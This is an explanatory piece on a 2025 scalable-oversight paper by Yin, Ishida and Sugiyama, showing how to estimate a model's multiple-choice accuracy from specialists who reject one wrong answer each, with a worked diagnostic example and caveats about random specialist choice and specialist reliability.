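Experts can sometimes rule out an answer even when they don't know the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K possible answers and one specialist for each. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist confirms it, they have an ordinary label. If the specialist rejects it, they know one wrong answer. Let q be the share of questions with a rejected answer on which the model chose something else. The estimated accuracy is

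A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, and the model chose the one a specialist had rejected in 30 of 300 cases. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of the three wrong diagnoses, so the rejections catch about a third of the model's errors. Since they caught errors in 10% of cases, the model was wrong in about 30%.

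Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections. That is about 4 times as many in this example, and about 12 times as many with ten possible diagnoses. Yin and colleagues checked the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and also used the estimates to improve AI agents.

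The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists volunteered only the diagnoses that were easiest to reject, the model would seldom have chosen those, and its accuracy would look too high. The right diagnosis must also be among the options.

The specialists must also be reliable within their own fields. Suppose that, with four options, a specialist wrongly rejects the correct diagnosis 5% of the time but never confirms a wrong one. A model that was always right would then have an estimated accuracy of about 95%. The agreement ceiling therefore still applies, but it depends on how well specialists answer narrow questions in their own fields, and they may do this much better than they could solve the whole problem. If those narrow judgments are accurate, the method can show that a model is more accurate than any of the specialists would be alone, even though none of them could have supplied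 all the answers.
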